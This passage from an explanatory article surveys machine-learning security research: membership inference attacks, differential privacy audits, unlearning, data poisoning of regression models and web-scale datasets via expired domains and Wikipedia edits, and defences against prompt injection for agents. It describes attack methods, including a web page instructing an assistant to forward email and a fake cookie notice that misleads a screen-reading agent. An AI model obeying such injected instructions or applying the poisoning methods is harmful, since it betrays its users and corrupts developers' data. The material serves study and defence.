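A large Λ is evidence of membership. Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, so φ is about 5. For an unusual picture, the two averages might be 6 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Then Λ = e⁴, or about 55 to 1 in favour of membership. For an easy picture, the averages might be 6.5 and 6, and the same φ gives Λ ≈ 0.5, which is slight evidence against membership.

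The table compares LiRA with earlier attacks, which Carlini and colleagues reran, using 256 shadow models where an attack needed them. Like LiRA, two of the earlier attacks account for the difficulty of each record. The attack by Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues sets a separate threshold for every record, and the one by Yunhui Long and colleagues makes confident guesses only about outliers. "TPR" is the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

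| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 TPR | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Watson | 59.1% | 1.3% | 70.1% | 5.4% |
| Sablayrolles | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| Long | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

At this false-positive rate, LiRA's gain over the best earlier attack is a little under fourfold. The gain passes tenfold, the figure Carlini and colleagues claimed, only at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. On a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, LiRA's true-positive rate was 1.4%, barely above the 1.1% for Watson's attack.

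LiRA also complicated the link between overfitting and leakage. One CIFAR-10 model was 100 times as vulnerable as another with the same gap between training and test accuracy. More accurate models also tended to leak more, contrary to hopes raised by the 2017 results that better models would be more private. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) offers a more useful warning sign, the ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data. This ratio is strongly related to LiRA's success, so a developer can monitor the risk without running an attack.

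### A cheaper attack from Shokri's group

LiRA's weakness is the amount of computation it needs, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged. A CIFAR model takes only six minutes to train, but the attack deteriorates quickly with fewer than 64 shadow models, and larger models need far more computation. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri argued in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023, published at ICML 2024) that this computation made LiRA useless for practical audits.

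Their attack, RMIA, compares a record x with other records as well as with other models. Let p_θ(x) be the probability that the target gives x's correct label, and p(x) the average probability from a few reference models, which play the part of shadow models. The attacker draws many random records z from the population and counts how often

[ p_θ(x) / p(x) ] / [ p_θ(z) / p(z) ] ≥ γ

where γ is a threshold of at least 1. If x beats most of the random records, he concludes that it was in the training data. A high ratio for x alone might only mean that the target is better than the reference models at everything, and the comparison with z allows for that.

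Zarifzadeh and colleagues mainly reported the AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 50%. With four reference models, RMIA reached 71.0% on CIFAR-10 and LiRA 67.0%. With 254, they were almost level at 72.3% and 72.0%, and LiRA was slightly ahead on CIFAR-100. RMIA still did better when no false positives were allowed, finding 3.15% of CIFAR-10 members compared with LiRA's 2.01%. The claim that RMIA wins in every scenario is therefore slightly too strong, but RMIA is the better choice for an auditor who can train only a few reference models.

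Zarifzadeh and colleagues also dispute one of the 2022 results. LiRA has a version that takes less computation and uses only shadow models trained without the record. Carlini and colleagues had found it nearly as good as the full attack, but Zarifzadeh and colleagues got much weaker results when they ran the published code.

### Auditing differential privacy

No failed attack can prove that a model is private, since a better attack may come along. Differential privacy offers a proof. A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

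Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε is small and δ is tiny, nobody can learn much from the model about whether a particular record was in the training data. DP-SGD, the usual method for training neural networks with differential privacy, limits the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise at every training step.

The proof gives an upper bound on leakage, and an attack gives a lower bound. In the Symposium paper *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues, including Papernot and Carlini (2021), measured the gap between the two. One algorithm picks the datasets D and D′, DP-SGD trains a model on one of them, and a second algorithm guesses which. After about 1,000 rounds, the error rates of these guesses give a lower bound on ε. Ignoring δ, that bound is the logarithm of the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate.

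Ordinary membership inference against a CIFAR-10 model with a proven ε of 4 gave rates of 0.017 and 0.002. Their ratio suggests an ε of about 2.1, but the counts were so small that the cautious estimate, at 95% confidence, was only 0.31. With 1,000 rounds, even a perfect attack couldn't have shown an ε above 5.60.

Nasr and colleagues then strengthened the attacker in five stages. The attacker could insert a malicious record, watch every intermediate version of the model, change the record as training went on, tamper with gradients directly, and finally choose the whole dataset. Seeing the intermediate versions helped surprisingly little, but the last attacker reached the proven upper limit on leakage, so nobody can improve the guarantee for DP-SGD without assuming a weaker attacker. If a company releases only a finished model, the real leakage is probably lower than the proof allows, though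 the experiments don't show by how much.

### Removing a record

Differential privacy limits a record's influence but doesn't reduce it to zero, so it doesn't satisfy someone who wants their data deleted. Retraining the model without the record removes that influence entirely. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), which the Symposium published in 2021, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran, Papernot and colleagues looked for a way to get the same guarantee with less computation.

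Their method, SISA, divides the training data into separate shards and trains a model on each. The models vote on every answer. When someone withdraws a record, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Within each shard, the operator adds the data to training in slices and saves a copy of the model before each one. If the record was in the thirtieth slice, retraining can start from the copy saved before that slice.

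With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletion requests on the purchase data 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Eight random requests usually hit six or seven different shards, which limits the speed-up. On ImageNet, with 39 requests, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. Accuracy there (counting an answer as right if the true label was among the top five) fell by 19 points, because each model had too little data to learn a hard task. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points.

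Papernot later signed the much more sceptical *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), along with Jagielski, Shmatikov and more than thirty others. The paper, which extends a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, distinguishes between removing data from a model and suppressing what the model produces. SISA does remove data, but an operator has to plan for it before training, so it cannot be applied to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B. Even partial retraining is very expensive at that scale.

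Removing data also may not have the effect people want. A model can still produce a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. The developers of the image model CommonCanvas used no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model can draw him because he appears in people's personal photographs. Filters and further training can make such outputs rarer, but the data still influences the weights, so these methods may not satisfy a law that requires deletion.

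The 2021 paper guaranteed only that a withdrawn record would no longer affect the model, and that guarantee still holds. Bogen and colleagues object to treating unlearning as a general solution for copyright, privacy and safety. They doubt it will ever achieve full legal compliance and suggest that regulators judge it as a reasonable best effort.

### Language models

Membership inference is harder against large language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of text and often use each passage only once or a few times, so a typical passage has little effect on the model. LiRA would also require an attacker to train many models of similar size. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues found that attacks that need less computation barely beat guessing on a family of open language models. They also found that some earlier attacks had succeeded because they were tested on training text and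 newer text, so an attack could work by distinguishing old text from new.

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov, Cooper and their colleagues ran LiRA, which takes a lot of computing, on models of GPT-2's design with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They used reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 70%. That would be poor evidence in a dispute over whether a company had used a particular document. A few unusual passages could still be very exposed, which Carlini and colleagues had warned an average could hide. The largest model tested is also far smaller than today's leading ones.

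Researchers are now working on fairer tests. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is a controlled study of OLMo 2, whose developer publishes its training data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark designed to exclude misleading differences between members and non-members.

A membership inference attack can help expose training data even if its average score is low. In 2021 Carlini, Tramèr, Jagielski and others recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. They had the model generate a large amount of text and used simple membership inference to pick out the passages it had probably memorised. The attack only had to work on the rare passages that the model could repeat, not on typical text.

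## Data poisoning, and the move into company laboratories

All three of Jagielski's papers at the Symposium involve data poisoning. In 2018, as a doctoral student, he helped show how much damage an attacker could do by controlling up to a fifth of a small dataset. By 2024 he was at Google DeepMind, and he co-wrote a paper showing that an attacker could buy control over part of a dataset of 400 million images for $60.

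### Poisoning a regression model

In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues studied linear regression, which predicts a number such as a price or a dose from a weighted sum of the inputs. Their attacker adds false records to the training data to make the model's predictions worse overall. He chooses both the inputs and the answer in each record, but they must stay within the normal range.

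In the tests, the attacker controlled between 4% and 20% of the training set. Jagielski and colleagues assumed that he could insert his records, for example by sending false readings from a few devices, and did not estimate the resources this would require. Both white-box and black-box attackers knew which algorithm the operator used. The white-box attacker also knew the genuine training data, while the black-box attacker had to collect similar data of his own.

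If D is the genuine data and P the set of false records, the attacker solves

maximise W(θ_P) over P, where θ_P minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

Here L is the quantity that the operator minimises in training, θ_P is the resulting model, and W is that model's error on clean data. The two problems are nested, because changing a false record also changes the model that the operator will train. The attack adjusts the false records in small steps, each in the direction that increases W most. Earlier attacks of this kind, on classifiers, fixed each false record's label and adjusted only its inputs. This attack also adjusts the answer and, with some other refinements, produced up to 6.83 times as much error as the older method.

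The worst attack multiplied the model's mean squared error by 155.7. Jagielski and colleagues also calculated how much an attack would change a model's predicted doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. With 20% of the data poisoned, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. (The researchers call some of these figures averages in the paper's text but list them as quantiles in its table.) With 8% poisoned, the dose still changed by about 75% or more for half of the patients.

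Their defence, TRIM, looks for the set of records that a single model can fit best. It first fits a model to n randomly chosen records, where n is the expected number of genuine records. It then selects the n records with the smallest errors from the whole dataset and refits the model to them, repeating this step until the error stops falling.

Suppose eight patients each need 30 mg of a drug per week, an attacker adds two records that say 100 mg, and the model predicts the average. Without a defence, it predicts 44 mg. If TRIM's first eight records include both false ones, its first prediction is 47.5 mg. That is 17.5 mg from the genuine records and 52.5 mg from the false ones, so TRIM drops the false ones and then predicts 30 mg. False records in a real attack are harder to spot because the attacker makes them resemble the genuine data.

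TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's, and took about 0.02 seconds on the two datasets for which the paper reports times. Older methods for handling outliers sometimes did worse than no defence. If the attacker adds α false records for every genuine one, the best solution to TRIM's optimisation problem is mathematically guaranteed to have an error of at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's training loss. That error is measured on a subset containing at least a fraction 1 − α of the genuine records. With one false record for every five genuine ones, the factor is 1.25.

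The guarantee covers the best possible choice of records, which TRIM may not find. TRIM also needs the number of false records as an input, which an operator usually won't know. Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM with their strongest attack, but they had designed that attack to hurt undefended models. An attack designed to defeat TRIM might have done more damage.

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger proposed a new black-box attack and a new defence in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020). They tested the defence on 26 datasets, compared with three in the 2018 paper.

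### Buying part of a web-scale dataset

Researchers studying poisoning had mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and they examined the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, a 2024 Symposium paper, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could get malicious data into a training set.

Datasets such as LAION-400M are too large and too legally awkward to distribute as images, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of the domains have since expired, and anyone who buys one can serve a different picture to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The attacker needs little skill and no inside knowledge, but can't change the captions or add addresses to the list.

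An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for at most $60 a year. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.01% of every dataset in the study and 0.61% of one of them. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but $1,000 would have been enough to control 0.1% of COYO-700M's images on the day it was released.

Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and only counted visitors. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack, and found none.

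To measure the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The images suitable for replacement were on domains that cost $1,000 altogether. They made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of attempts, and made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable in more than 90%.

That share is 80,000 times smaller than the 20% in the 2018 paper, but the attacks have different goals. Making a model wrong about one picture takes far less influence than making it wrong about most patients, so the comparison doesn't show that large models are easier to poison than small ones.

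The main remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check the hashes.

However, websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard more than half of the usable data. A hash check also misses images that were already malicious when the maintainer first saw them. TRIM, by contrast, needs no trusted earlier copy because it evaluates records by how well they fit.

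A second attack targeted the periodic copies of Wikipedia that many developers use for training. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before a copy is made stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits, without making any of their own, that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. They admitted that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried it on that scale. They suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back to give trusted editors time to correct it.

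Other researchers now cite the paper as evidence that poisoning is realistic. In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) considered organisations that keep sensitive records out of training and use them only to select similar public data. The attacker plants a few marked images in the public pool whose selection depends heavily on whether a certain private record is present. If the finished model has learned the marked images, that record probably helped guide the selection, so a model can leak private data it never trained on.

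### Papers at other conferences

Adversarial machine learning spread well beyond the Symposium between 2018 and 2024. The table illustrates this with Carlini's publications, as listed on dblp up to August 2025. It leaves out workshops and some smaller venues.

| Venue | 2012–2017 | 2018–2021 | 2022–August 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR | 0 | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| USENIX Security | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
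| The Symposium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| ACM CCS | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SaTML | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Carlini kept publishing at security conferences. He had five papers at the Symposium, USENIX Security and CCS in the first period, six in the second and seven in the third. He also published at machine learning conferences, beginning with the attack on obfuscated gradients at ICML in 2018. At least four of the 36 papers are about training models on mostly unlabelled data rather than security. Carlini's home page lists three best paper awards from ICML, two from USENIX Security and one from the Symposium.

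Shmatikov stayed closer to security conferences, though he has also published at machine learning conferences, including NeurIPS in 2019. Besides his four machine learning papers at the Symposium, he co-wrote a 2017 CCS paper on models that memorise too much and a 2021 USENIX Security paper on backdoors.

Two of Carlini's papers appeared at cryptography conferences. At CRYPTO in 2020, he, Jagielski and Ilya Mironov showed how to recover a neural network's weights by querying it, producing a copy that matched the original to about 30 bits of precision. At EUROCRYPT in 2025, he, the cryptographer Adi Shamir and others addressed the harder case in which the attacker sees only the model's final label.

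The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) is a newer venue devoted to this kind of work. Papernot co-founded it, and Carlini had papers there in 2023 and 2024.

### Where the eight work now

The 2018 poisoning paper had six authors, all at universities, though Battista Biggio also had a post at the company Pluribus One. The 2024 paper had nine authors, seven of whom worked at companies, including five at Google.

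Carlini joined Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI laboratories, when he finished his doctorate in 2018. Jagielski was an intern there in 2019 and later took a research job at Google. According to his home page, last updated in 2023, he worked at Google DeepMind on a team led by Andreas Terzis, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper. By March 2026 Jagielski was at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to the affiliations listed in Wahdany and colleagues.

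Carlini had moved to Anthropic a year earlier. Terzis co-wrote an Anthropic report from April 2026, so three of the four Google DeepMind researchers who wrote the 2024 paper have apparently moved to Anthropic.

Papernot (2018) wrote *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, an overview of the field, while at Google Brain. By the following August, when he gave a talk with the same title (Papernot, 2019), he was at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. He still holds both posts and also has one at Google DeepMind.

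The other five are still academics, including Shmatikov, who is at Cornell Tech in New York. Only Carlini and Jagielski have left universities for company laboratories, although Papernot and Tramèr have also worked in one.

Some of the academics have a large say in what the Symposium publishes. Its *Organizing Committee* page lists Oprea as general chair of the 2026 meeting, and Nita-Rotaru and Papernot as programme chairs. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru were Jagielski's advisers. Papernot is listed under Google DeepMind as well as Toronto and Vector, so company laboratories now also have influence over how the conference is run.

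### Why Carlini left Google DeepMind

*Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), a shortened version of a document he had sent to colleagues, explains his move. He had considered Google Brain a dream job when he joined, but after Google merged it into DeepMind, he wrote, getting papers approved for publication became considerably harder.

He believes that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems secure and researchers need to learn from each other. He also thinks that papers should state results plainly, without promotional enthusiasm or legalistic caution. He felt that DeepMind's leaders didn't share these beliefs. He praised his colleagues and immediate managers, and said he had been able to publish as much as he did only by pushing ahead regardless of the rules.

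This is Carlini's side of a disagreement, and he chose not to publish the details of his complaints. His publication record doesn't settle it. dblp lists 16 preprints by him for 2023 and 15 for 2024, leaving out a duplicate, so there was no obvious slowdown. But he had already written that it might look from outside as though he was publishing without trouble, and the counts don't show whether company reviewers had delayed or softened the papers.

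Besides Anthropic, he considered starting a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders, and briefly thought about a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence large models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at supervising it, and that a company job would be easier to leave if it went badly.

He knew he was leaving one large AI company for another. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from its founders to junior researchers, and concluded that they were willing to share safety research but kept their methods for building better models private. His written answer to whether he trusted the company completely was "Absolutely not." He acknowledged that he had received special treatment and that other researchers might not get the same assurances.

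He planned to stay for a year and then think again. He was still publishing with Anthropic after that year, but much of his recent work is now about what language models can do to other software. In February 2026 he described having a team of Claude models build a C compiler, as recorded in programmer Simon Willison's running notes on his work, *12 posts tagged "nicholas-carlini"*.

In April he was first author of *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), about a model so good at computer security tasks that Anthropic launched a project to use it to secure critical software. In May he co-wrote *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic published both reports on its own websites, which is quick but involves no conference review.

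In June, Willison noted an Axios report that Carlini and two colleagues were meeting the US Commerce Department about export controls on Anthropic's models. The government had acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Carlini had warned for years that such weaknesses are hard to remove.

### Protecting agents from injected instructions

Some of the eight still work together across companies and universities. One subject they work on is prompt injection, an attack on language models that read outside material while carrying out a task. If a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to forward the user's email, the model may follow that instruction, because it receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text.

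*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AISec workshop, proposed a defence that developers can switch on when they need it. Its co-authors include Wagner, at Berkeley, and Carlini, who listed both Google DeepMind and Anthropic as affiliations.

The provider adds five artificial tokens to the model's vocabulary and tunes the numbers that represent them, about 20,000 in all, to make the model ignore instructions in outside data. The model's own weights don't change. Developers can put the five tokens before the input when they want protection and leave them out when they don't.

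On a benchmark of more than 31,000 examples, handwritten injections succeeded against the defence only 0.24% of the time, averaged over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On a different benchmark, Chen and colleagues used gradients to search for stronger injections, and the defence reduced the success rate of these from 95.2% to 48.8%. As with defensive distillation, testing only weak attacks would have made the defence look far more effective than it was, but this time the researchers who designed the defence reported the stronger test themselves.

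Another approach keeps the outside material away from the part of the system that makes decisions. Edoardo Debenedetti, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues described such a system, CaMeL, in a 2025 preprint. One language model writes a complete plan from the user's request without seeing any outside data. A second model reads that data but can't add steps to the plan.

This is harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, because it normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a January 2026 preprint by Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, adapted the design to such agents. Its authors, who include Papernot and Tramèr, come from Cambridge, Toronto, ETH Zürich and the company AI Sequrity.

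Their planner tries to anticipate everything that might appear on the screen and writes a branch for each case. At each branch, a separate model looks at the screen and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cookie prompt is showing. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in an earlier test of CaMeL on tasks that didn't involve a screen. With this protection, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

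In return, an injected instruction can't make the agent do anything outside the plan, but an attacker can still trick it into taking the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. They also altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the model reading the screen would report the wrong place to click. The altered advertisement is an adversarial example much like those Carlini and Wagner computed in 2016.
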